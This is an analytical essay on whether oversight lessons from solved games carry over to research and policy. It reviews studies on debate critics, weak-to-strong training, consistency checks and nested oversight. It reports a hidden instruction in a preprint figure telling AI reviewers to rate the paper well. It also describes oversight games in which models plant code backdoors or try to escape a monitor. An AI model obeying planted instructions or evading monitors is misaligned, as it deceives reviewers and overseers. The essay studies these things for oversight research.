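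A proof checker also labels less than a tablebase, which marks every losing move as well as every winning one. Lean certifies a claim once somebody has written a complete proof. Without one, the claim may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove or merely tedious to write out. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Nobody can say which of the roughly 3,600 that produced no manuscript the model came close to solving. A collection of successful proofs also lacks the certified wrong answers that an experiment on oversight needs.

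Empirical research has no checker like Lean. Laboratories can repeat experiments, statisticians can reanalyse data, and reviewers can look for inconsistencies, but these checks are slow and each covers only some of the possible errors. Even the simplest check, whether the cited works exist, sometimes fails. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* and the reports alongside it describe an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A program can catch these references, but it is much harder to catch a real reference that doesn't support the claim.

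Somebody hid an instruction in a figure in a preprint, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, telling any AI reviewer to give the paper a good review. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in published research, found it, and the publisher later retracted the paper. Authors can try to influence AI and human reviewers, but no such attempt would change the value a tablebase returns.

Another case shows how indirect the evidence can be. A psychology journal published a survey of 1,923 adults about using AI at work. Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher at the University of Bern, noticed that the bars in one chart did not match the numbers printed on them. The journal eventually retracted the paper because its author would not share the data. The retraction left readers with no good reason to believe the result, but it did not show whether the result was false.

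Conceptual research has even fewer checks. A paper might propose a definition of scheming, or argue that good behaviour in tests is strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. No experiment settles whether a definition is the right one. Other researchers look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and over years they may adopt the idea or drop it. Their agreement is evidence, but it can be wrong, as it was when nineteenth-century physicists agreed that light travelled through an aether. Much of the work of judging whether an AI model is safe to deploy is conceptual in this way.

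### Policy: late results, missing branches and disputed goals

Rittel and Webber contrasted policy problems with chess. One of their examples of a "tame" problem was a player trying to force checkmate in five moves, who knows exactly what the task is and whether it is done. A planner facing a "wicked" problem has no such test. A policy's consequences keep spreading for years, and a late one may outweigh all the earlier benefits, so the planner can never calculate a final result. The planner also can't practise without affecting other people. A lost game of chess rarely matters to anyone who wasn't playing, but a motorway built as an experiment continues to affect the city even if it fails.

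Suppose the government requires a great deal of outside testing before a company releases an AI model, and five years pass without a serious accident. The testing may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. Officials can compare countries with different rules, but those countries also differ in their companies and courts. A government can use randomised trials to estimate the effects of small, repeated decisions, such as how to word a tax reminder, but it can't randomise a one-off national decision about frontier AI.

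Forecasts are a useful substitute for exact values because people can score them. If an adviser says that a rule will delay releases by six months and the government adopts it, people can later check whether the adviser was right. But they can't score forecasts about the policies that the government rejected, so a misleading adviser could safely lie about those.

Even if every forecast were perfect, people could still disagree about goals, and more computation wouldn't settle who is right. Suppose officials know for certain that strict testing leads to one serious accident and a 12-month delay, while light testing leads to three accidents and a two-month delay. Strict testing prevents two accidents but adds ten months of delay, so it is the better choice only for people who think avoiding one accident is worth more than five months of delay.

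Barak and Edelman suggest keeping AI as an adviser that explains how a decision would improve some measure people understand, such as a company's revenue or market share. This gives an overseer something to check, but it also substitutes the measure for the goal, and a policy can do well on the measure and badly on everything else. Hindsight doesn't always solve this problem. They mention Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as a leader whose success or failure is still hard to judge.

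### Judges who don't know the answer

Experimenters can imitate part of this situation by giving a weak judge a question whose answer they know and the judge does not. Elasky and colleagues did this with 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, to find out whether the judge's verdicts would be good enough to use as rewards in training. A strong model proposed a solution and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In one version, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer. In the other, a critic from the same strong model decided whether it agreed and then argued its view.

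They scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also examined how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
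| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of five pairings, though the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Later rounds of argument did not measurably change the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are few, and that they did not test whether the pattern holds where no program can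 grade the answer.

They advise anyone using the method to check beforehand that the critic beats the judge on the kind of task in question. This is easy for code with good tests. For research proposals, it would require a set of proposals with known verdicts, and if there were many of those, the judge would have little need for a critic. So the sceptical argument still applies even after a successful experiment, because people can't confirm that the critic beats the judge on the tasks they care about. They could still read transcripts to see whether the judge was doing any checking, which needs no answer key and would have given warning of both failures here.

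Human judges have problems too. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered alone, questioned a language model, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

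People scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's own answers, so the improvement does not show successful oversight. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. This group did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong, and in 20 of those the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

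In a second study, people researched a model's answers online, and their confidence in the answers rose even when the answers were wrong. An overseer's confidence after careful research is a natural substitute for an exact value, but in this study it would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Some of that success probably came from participants who knew things the model did not. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. This advantage in knowledge will shrink as models improve, and people will have none where models surpass the best humans.

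The language models in these two studies came out in 2023, and Lojban grammar is very different from policy. A solved game could reproduce the same design with far better labels and a much stronger adviser. But without an answer key, Recchia and colleagues would have seen only that people changed their minds after thoughtful conversations and became more confident. They could not have known that these people were doing worse than the model alone. An organisation overseeing open-ended work is in the same position because it has no answer key.

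### More domains are gaining checkers

The obvious reply is that fewer and fewer tasks lack an exact value. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and writes a proof, while a separate program verifies every step. The system has sometimes produced a complete proof for an open research problem in about a day. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts the total computing cost of ten such results, each with a Lean certificate, at roughly $2,000. At that price, mathematical results without a formal proof may soon be rare. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will also help security by greatly extending the range of software that people can formally verify.

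Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a model about an argument the person could not have produced. Passing a check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim would pass it, whatever the model says. If that limit is q for every check, a false claim passes k checks in a row with probability at most q^k.

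One of their examples is multiplying matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. To test whether A times B equals C, the reviewer picks a random column r of zeros and ones, works out A(Br) and Cr, and compares them. This takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so it passes five checks at most once in 32. Other checks are much weaker. If a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random misses the fault 98 per cent of the time, and 50 such checks still miss it 36 per cent of the time. Extra checks also give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. Someone who carries out each check correctly 95 per cent of the time has up to a 23 per cent chance of rejecting a true claim during five checks.

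The limit q has to come from the task itself. It is known for matrices, schedules and anything stated in Lean. Nobody knows it for the claim that a new AI model is not scheming, because nobody knows how often a scheming model would pass a given honesty test. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements with no definite truth value, including whether a policy's benefits are worth its costs.

Splitting a large question into small ones makes parts of it easier to check. A program can confirm that a paper's references exist and that its statistics follow from its data, and a reviewer can run its code. But people then have to combine the results into an overall judgement. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Some judges caught invalid steps, but their judgements varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

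When a program can verify a proof or a security property, people no longer need to judge it, so overseers are left with work for which nobody has found a check with a known limit. Progress in formal proof reduces the amount of such work, but what remains still has no exact value to look up, unlike a position in Connect Four. Formal proof also gives experimenters an alternative to solved games, because a false mathematical claim with a machine-checked refutation is a certified mistake on a problem much closer to research.

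## The case for partial transfer, and methods tried on both kinds of task

Research proposals have no value oracle, so a success rate from Connect Four can't be applied to them, but people can still learn how overseers go wrong. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judges that gained little from a critic tended to repeat its objections without checking them. A chess player listening to an adviser or an official reading a safety report can make the same mistake. But the size of the gain in the other pairings of judge and critic applies only to those models and problems.

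The middle view builds on cases like this. It holds that mechanisms and failures may carry over from games while measured quantities do not. A mechanism is the series of steps by which a method produces its result. In this case, the critic objects, the judge checks the objection, and the judge's verdict improves. This view accepts most of the sceptics' points about numbers and still gives game experiments a use. But it needs a defence, because mechanisms can also differ between a game and a research office. A mechanism doesn't necessarily carry over just because nobody has identified such a difference. Mayo (2008), writing about laboratory experiments in economics, calls it an "argument from ignorance" to claim that an effect holds outside the laboratory simply because no critic has pinpointed why it wouldn't.

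### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They use rats to test whether a substance causes cancer, because they can't ethically give it to people, and then have to decide what the result means for people. The philosopher Daniel Steel analysed such inferences in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Researchers study a model, such as the rat, because they can learn only so much by studying the target, such as humans, directly. But to know that the model resembles the target in the ways that matter, they seem to need knowledge of the target that they lack, and if they had it, they wouldn't need the model. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

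A company has the same circular problem if it wants to know whether a protocol that catches planted blunders in chess endings will catch flaws in safety research. To confirm that chess is a good model, it would need enough papers whose flaws it already knew, but then it could test the protocol on those papers and ignore the chess results.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps from cause to effect in the model, then compare the model with the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. A late step is especially informative if every route to the effect passes through it, because any earlier difference that changes the effect would show up there.

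His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that come from mould. They caused cancer in rats but, as far as researchers could find, not in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many of those people also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, so researchers needed to know which animal was the better guide to humans. Mice detoxify the poison very effectively at a late stage of metabolism, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as cells in living rats. Researchers could make these comparisons without following the whole process in a living person. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* similarly concludes from the development of statins that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers show that the mechanisms match.

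Researchers can try something similar with oversight, because they can watch some of the steps even when they don't know the right answer. Suppose judges of Connect Four advice succeed only when they play through the critic's objection. If transcripts of research reviews show judges doing no such checking, the company has good reason to expect poor results there, even without knowing which papers are flawed. The reverse inference is weaker. Judges who check diligently in both settings may still do worse on the research reviews, because they may lack the knowledge to see what is wrong.

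Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows why the aflatoxin case was relatively easy. People had already eaten the poison and fallen ill, so researchers had an effect to explain. Khosrowi contrasts this with the harder task of predicting the effects of introducing something new. Bed nets, for instance, prevent malaria if people hang them properly, but in some places people have used them as fishing nets. Where nobody has handed out nets, existing data cannot show what share of them people would hang. Predicting how a protocol will work on an AI system more capable than any yet built is a task of this harder kind.

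Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process and asking people about the rest. Scientists can try the insecticide on local mosquitoes, and residents can say what they would do with a free net. These checks won't measure the size of the effect, but they can reveal that an important step is missing. An AI company could likewise plant errors in research papers and watch how its own reviewers handle them. But people would have devised those errors, so the exercise would reveal little about flaws beyond human ability to spot.

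Models and targets can differ in what cases they contain, in how strongly a factor matters, or in whether a causal route exists. Khosrowi illustrates the first two with schools. Suppose smaller classes raise test scores by b + gW points, where W is the quality of the teachers and g is how much that quality matters. If b is 2, g is 1 and W is 3, the gain is 5 points. A researcher who knows that W is 1 in another district can predict a gain of 3 points there, but only if b and g are the same in both districts. If g is −0.5 there, the gain is 1.5 points.

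In an oversight experiment, W might be the difference in ability between the overseer and the system, and g might be how much each point of that difference changes the success rate. Researchers can estimate W in almost any domain by giving both models the same general tests. But to estimate g for research or policy, they need graded examples of oversight on research or policy, which leads back to the same circular problem.

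### Choosing a target and checking the differences

In *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, Guala (2003) argues against an extreme form of scepticism, the sociologist Bruno Latour's claim that experimental results never really leave the laboratory. Latour argued that Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine worked only on farms where people repeated Pasteur's laboratory practices exactly, and that it often failed in Italy, where they did not. Guala agrees that the lesson of an experiment is local, but thinks researchers can extend it by checking for particular mistakes.

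Researchers who want to apply an experiment's result elsewhere have to start by naming a specific target setting, because nobody can test the general worry that a result might fail "outside the laboratory". They then ask whether each known difference between the experiment and the target would make the conclusion wrong. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, so a resemblance is good evidence only if it would be unlikely without a similar causal mechanism in both places.

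By this standard, it is better to ask whether a judge that catches false claims about Connect Four will also catch false claims that a code change meets its written specification than to ask whether solved games tell us about open-ended tasks, which is too broad to answer. The claims about code may be longer, and the specification may be ambiguous. A researcher can add such differences to the game one at a time. If the judge does worse when the adviser's explanations are ten times as long, length matters; otherwise, the objection about length is weaker, though the others remain. Miller and colleagues proposed similar variations on their chess experiment.

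This approach stops working before it reaches policy questions. Longer explanations don't change the value of any position, but if the rules are ambiguous enough that players can reasonably disagree about who has won, the researcher no longer has a table of correct values to grade them against.

Sometimes people can instead change the target to match conditions they have already tested. In *From the Laboratory to the Outside World* (2005), Guala observes that applied science often succeeds this way. A television set worked in any living room because engineers had shielded its cathode rays inside a box, under conditions they had tested repeatedly. A software company can do something similar by accepting AI-written code only if it comes with a formal specification and a machine-checked proof. This makes the coding task more like a solved game, but it doesn't show that other coding tasks already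 resembled one.

Even a well-supported comparison can go out of date. Steel discusses an irrigation project that let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. At first both rich and poor villagers gained. Then the tighter schedule made it worthwhile for landowners to rent harvesting machines, and the wages of the poorest villagers fell. Trott calls this a structure-altering intervention because the project changed the system that planners had studied. Training an AI system on an overseer's verdicts could have a similar effect, since the system would learn what that overseer approves. In a solved game, researchers can keep training an adviser against the same overseer and measure exactly how many bad moves the overseer starts to accept.

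### Whether failure is stronger evidence than success

A natural argument for partial transfer starts from the sceptics' point that a game's fixed rules and undisputed results help a weak overseer. If an overseer can't catch mistakes even with that help, it surely won't catch them in a research programme. Success in the game would be much weaker evidence of how well the overseer would do in research.

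Guala makes the argument more precise with Mayo's idea of a severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test when it correctly predicts a result that would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were false. An easy game is not a severe test of whether a protocol works on research, because many protocols that would fail on research could still succeed in the game.

Suppose a researcher thinks at first that a protocol is as likely as not to work on research. Suppose also that 95 per cent of protocols that work on research would pass in the game, and that 60 per cent of those that don't would pass too. After a pass, the chance that the protocol works on research is

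0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

and after a failure it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11%

A failure changes the researcher's estimate much more than a pass does, but this depends on the 95 per cent figure, which assumes that the game is easier than research. If the game is difficult in ways that research is not, perhaps only 70 per cent of the protocols that work on research would pass. A failure would then lower the chance that the protocol works on research from 50 to 43 per cent, and a pass would raise it to 54, so the researcher would learn little from either result.

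Some overseers may find a game harder to judge than research. A language model has learned from a lot of writing about science and programming, but may have seen little about chess endgames with two bishops against a knight. A human reviewer may sense that a surprising claim in a paper conflicts with other things they know, but may have no such clue when judging an unfamiliar endgame position.

The cause of a failure therefore matters more than the failure itself. If a judge ignores simple objections that it could have checked, that habit is likely to cause trouble with harder objections. A failure caused by misreading the board notation has almost no bearing on research. Researchers have to read the transcripts to tell these cases apart.

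When researchers know how two settings differ, a result from one can also set a limit on the result in the other. In the aflatoxin research, the poison left fewer damaged sites on rat DNA than on human DNA. Trott explains that the effect in rats could therefore serve as a lower bound on the effect in humans, although part of the difference might come from comparing living rats with human cells in a dish. Similarly, if an overseer misses 20 per cent of false claims in a game, and researchers can show that every relevant step of checking is harder in safety research, they can expect it to miss at least 20 per cent there, though the true figure could be much higher.

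### Contradictions in chess, forecasts and legal judgments

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for contradictions between an AI system's answers, both in a game and on two tasks that have no answer key. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, for example, must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If the second number is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

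In general, the tester picks questions x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy a relation P, which guarantees that the true answers satisfy a relation Q. If the system's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one is wrong. The tester needs to understand both relations but doesn't need to know any of the answers. Of the methods in this section, the case for transfer is strongest for this one, because a contradiction proves an error in a forecast for the same reason it does in a game.

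The chess engine was Leela, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The researchers tested it on 400,000 positions from master games and 200,000 artificial positions without pawns. They also asked GPT-4 to forecast events and GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail.

| System and task | What should hold | Share of cases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, chess | Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns changes nothing | 0.6% |
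| Leela, chess | Playing the engine's recommended move changes nothing | 0.2% |
| Leela, chess | Playing the only legal move changes nothing | 0.05% |
| Leela, chess | Swapping the two players' positions changes nothing | 0.01% |
| GPT-4, forecasts | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4, forecasts | Rewording a question changes nothing | 12.5% |
| GPT-4, forecasts | Records and running totals move only in the possible direction | 16.0% |
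| GPT-4, forecasts | Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, bail | A worse criminal record never wins bail for a suspect who was refused it | 5% |

The chess figures count evaluations that differ by more than 0.25, and the forecasting figures count violations above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rates do not rank the tasks. The rates also depend on the system's ability. Leela played far better than any human, while the language models of 2023 were probably worse forecasters than people.

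All three tasks produced contradictions that an ordinary person could recognise. Deliberate searching found more of them than random sampling in chess and in a second legal experiment. In chess, an algorithm that evolved awkward positions found up to nine times as many of the most serious failures. The legal experiment used a smaller model to predict whether cases involved human rights violations. The model rarely changed its decision when the researchers reworded a random fact, but it reversed half of its "no violation" predictions when they reworded the fact it relied on most.

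The remedies were less consistent. Giving Leela eight times as much search, from 400 to 3,200 evaluated positions per decision, cut failures on recommended moves by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. GPT-4 failed far less often than GPT-3.5-turbo on three of the forecasting checks, but only slightly less often on Bayes' rule (58.8 against 68.6 per cent). Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced failures on opposites from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. There is little reason to expect a failure rate to carry over from chess if improvement on one check doesn't carry over to another check on the same forecasts.

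None of the chess positions came from the solved part of the game. Complete tablebases stop at seven pieces, while the artificial positions had eight and the others at least ten. When two evaluations contradicted each other, the researchers could prove that one was wrong, but not which, and they couldn't count the errors that caused no contradiction. Running the same checks on positions with seven or fewer pieces, and comparing every evaluation with the tablebase, would show which evaluations were wrong and how many errors the checks missed.

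That experiment would be valuable because a forecaster can easily be consistent without being right. One who answers "50 per cent" to every question satisfies the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule while knowing nothing about the future. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing their checks is no reason to trust a model completely, and that the method does not yet suit predictions that affect their own outcomes. If an adviser forecasts an accident and a government tightens its rules in response, the new rules may prevent the accident. Comparing answers given in parallel won't capture this effect.

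The engines and language models in this study are now outdated, and so are their failure rates. The reasoning behind the checks applies equally well to newer models, though a better model may contradict itself too rarely for the checks to catch it without a deliberate search.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Also in 2023, a team at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn the right lesson from a weak teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) first trained a small model on correct answers. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

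gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that scores 75 per cent has recovered half the gap between them. A student that only imitates its supervisor would also score 60 per cent, and so recover none of the gap.

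Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 sets of two-answer language questions, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| | Language questions | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
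| Gap recovered by plain training | over 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% at best | about 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Effect of a larger student | recovers more | recovers less | little change |
| Effect of training through models of intermediate size | small gain | clear gain, especially for large students | no gain |

In all three settings, students nearly always did better than their supervisors. They also copied some of the supervisors' mistakes, and larger students copied less than smaller ones. If the middle view is right, patterns like these should still hold when the task changes.

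But copying the supervisor less didn't help equally on every task. When there are only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, but in chess it can reject the supervisor's bad move and choose a different bad move. This may partly explain why larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap on chess even though they agreed with their supervisors less. Some strong students with very weak supervisors recovered part of the gap but still did worse at chess than they had before this training.

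The remedies also depended on the task. For the language questions, Burns and colleagues trained student models partly on their own confident answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the largest students, these answers eventually made up three-quarters of the training target. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training. For reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the replies, without showing which ones people preferred, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

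A researcher who had tried only chess might have concluded that weak supervision works worse as students grow, and that intermediate models are the solution. The results on the language questions contradict the first conclusion and only slightly support the second. So the discouraging result in chess would have been a poor guide to another task. Chess wasn't the easy case for these models, so the results don't refute the argument that failure in an easy game is strong evidence. But they show that a researcher can't assume a game is easy just because its rules are simple.

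These puzzles had no exact solution in the sense that Connect Four does. Full chess remains unsolved, and Burns and colleagues treated the first move of each solution listed by the chess site Lichess as correct. Reward modelling is even further from a solved game, because its labels record what people preferred. If people prefer a persuasive but mistaken reply, a model that predicts that preference is marked correct.

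Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results might be too optimistic about superhuman AI. Future models may be very good at predicting what humans will say, and so may imitate human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 imitated those of a smaller model. The training data also contained plenty of human-level work, but no human has demonstrated superhuman abilities, so those might be harder to bring out. Both concerns apply to chess as well as language, so including chess among the tasks didn't remove them.

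The same uneven pattern appeared with newer models in 2026, when Elasky and colleagues' critics helped some weak judges and not others. A 2025 study that began with a solved game revisited the idea of working upwards through intermediate models.

### One curve and four oversight games

Engels and colleagues wanted a formula for how oversight changes as models become more capable. They treated it as a contest between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat the oversight. Each model got two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the other side's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

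p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 per cent. An overseer 400 points behind wins 9 per cent of the time.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of ability g₁, a model can't really play, and its rating E is flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises in a straight line:

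E = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here E₁ is the rating on the lower plateau, g is general ability and α is the slope. Above g₂, more ability doesn't raise the rating. Results for Counting to 21 roughly followed this pattern of plateau, rise and saturation, with some scatter among the weaker models.

The upper plateau in counting to 21 comes from the game's known optimal strategy, which the four later oversight games lack. The solved game showed Engels and colleagues what shape to look for, but they left out the plateau, its most distinctive feature, when they later calculated how oversight would fare against stronger systems. For those calculations, they assumed that ratings would keep rising without a ceiling.

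| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Other side's rating as ability rises | Estimated success of nested oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden opponent | rises more steeply | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer recognises a tampered program | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
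| Wargames | A monitor contains an AI system in a simulated story | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

Greater ability helped at least one side in every game, but it helped overseers more in three of them and their opponents more in Backdoor Code. In Khosrowi's terms, this is a difference in how strongly a factor matters, and knowing both models' general ratings wouldn't correct for it. The effect of ability could also vary within one game. Judges improved with ability on three of the four sets of debate questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither side's results changed much.

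It can also be hard to tell from a slope what caused it. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to produce tampered programs that worked. Among working programs, the reviewer was no more likely to miss the tampering when a stronger model had written the code. The slope was therefore steep because stronger models were better at programming, not because they were better at deception. Someone who saw only the ratings could easily draw the wrong conclusion about other kinds of oversight.

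None of the four games has an exact solution. Players in Mafia don't know one another's roles and persuade each other in open conversation. Debate and Backdoor Code have checkable outcomes, because Debate's questions come with reference answers and tests reveal whether a program in Backdoor Code misbehaves. But nobody has computed the best arguments or the best review. In Wargames, another language model narrates the story and decides at the end whether the AI system has escaped. Its decision is an opinion, so this game has much the same labelling problem as policy.

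The last column of the table covers nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Burns and colleagues found that such steps helped with chess puzzles. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

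Suppose each point of general ability adds one rating point, whether a system is overseeing or being overseen, and that the target system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. If the game favours overseers by 400 points at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. Adding a third step lowers the total to 56 per cent. If the game favours neither side at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps succeed only 6 per cent of the time. Whether intermediate models help therefore depends on how much the task favours the overseer at equal ability.

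The estimates for the four games come from applying this calculation to the fitted lines, with the best number of steps in each case. Engels and colleagues did not run these chains of oversight. The 14 models they used in early 2025 spanned only 274 points of general ability, so they measured no gap as large as 400 points. The figure for Debate also looks better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while an overseer who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

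Engels and colleagues conclude that people should look for oversight tasks that favour the overseer when both sides are equally able, and in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the other side. This advice could apply to research as well as to Mafia. But to follow it for safety research, a company would have to measure how much greater ability helps each side, and someone would have to judge whether the overseer had won each contest.

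## Does a pattern found on small boards hold on large ones?

Exact values can be computed only for small enough games, so lessons about oversight from solved games have to be extrapolated to larger problems. This would be safer if results on small boards had reliably predicted results on large ones. Researchers have tested such predictions, but have mostly measured how well programs play rather than how well anyone oversees them.

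### How quickly games outgrow their tables

| Game, or part of one | Positions | Exact values available |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | about 10¹² | every position |
| Checkers with up to ten pieces | 3.9 × 10¹³ | every position |
| Chess with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | every position |
| Chess with eight pieces, including opposing pawns | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | every position |
| Chess with any eight pieces | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | mainly the opposing-pawn positions |
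| Checkers, whole game | about 5 × 10²⁰ | the starting position, with a strategy from it |
| Hex on a 7×7 board | about 10²² | any position, from a specialised solver |
| Chess, whole game | about 5 × 10⁴⁴ | endings only |
| Go on a 19×19 board | about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | a few special endings |

The figures for Connect Four and Hex come from Boige and colleagues, and those for chess endings come from Lichess's *Op1*, which describes the newest chess tables. The computer scientist John Tromp calculated the number of legal Go positions and estimated the number for chess.

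Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007 without evaluating most of its positions. They built a database of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, which takes up 237 gigabytes according to Garrido Merchán, and searched forward from the start of the game until they reached it. This proved that perfect play ends in a draw, but the database covers only about one checkers position in 13 million, so an experimenter who wanted to grade an overseer on ordinary middle-game positions would find most of them missing.

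Adding an eighth piece to a seven-piece chess ending multiplies the number of legal positions by about 90, after allowing for symmetry and identical pieces. The new piece can stand on any of the 57 empty squares and can be any of five kinds in either colour. Pawns add to the work because each can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. To compute king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, a program must first have the results of 175 other eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce the 175 to eight but would make some results wrong.

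Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas avoided most of this work by choosing positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a position covered by the existing seven-piece tables. These positions make up 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. Their tables fill 63 tebibytes, and a complete eight-piece set would need nearly 5,000 if the other positions compressed equally well. Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

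Solving chess endgames with even one more piece gives exact values for positions that experts have struggled to judge. Analysts needed about thirty years to show convincingly that one bishop move was Black's only way to draw in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, and anyone can now look up the answer.

Go has no equivalent of these tables. Haque, Husna and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that captures simplify a chess game towards its end, while a Go board fills with stones and stays complicated.

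### Predicting play on larger Hex boards

The best evidence for extrapolation comes from Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 agents, with different network sizes and training lengths, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents and rated the snapshots by playing them against one another. To anchor the ratings, Jones also played the best agents against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set the rating for perfect play at 0.

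Jones then found the best rating that any agent reached for a given amount of training. If n is the width of the board and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the fitted relation is

rating = 510 log₁₀ C − 430n − 4,400

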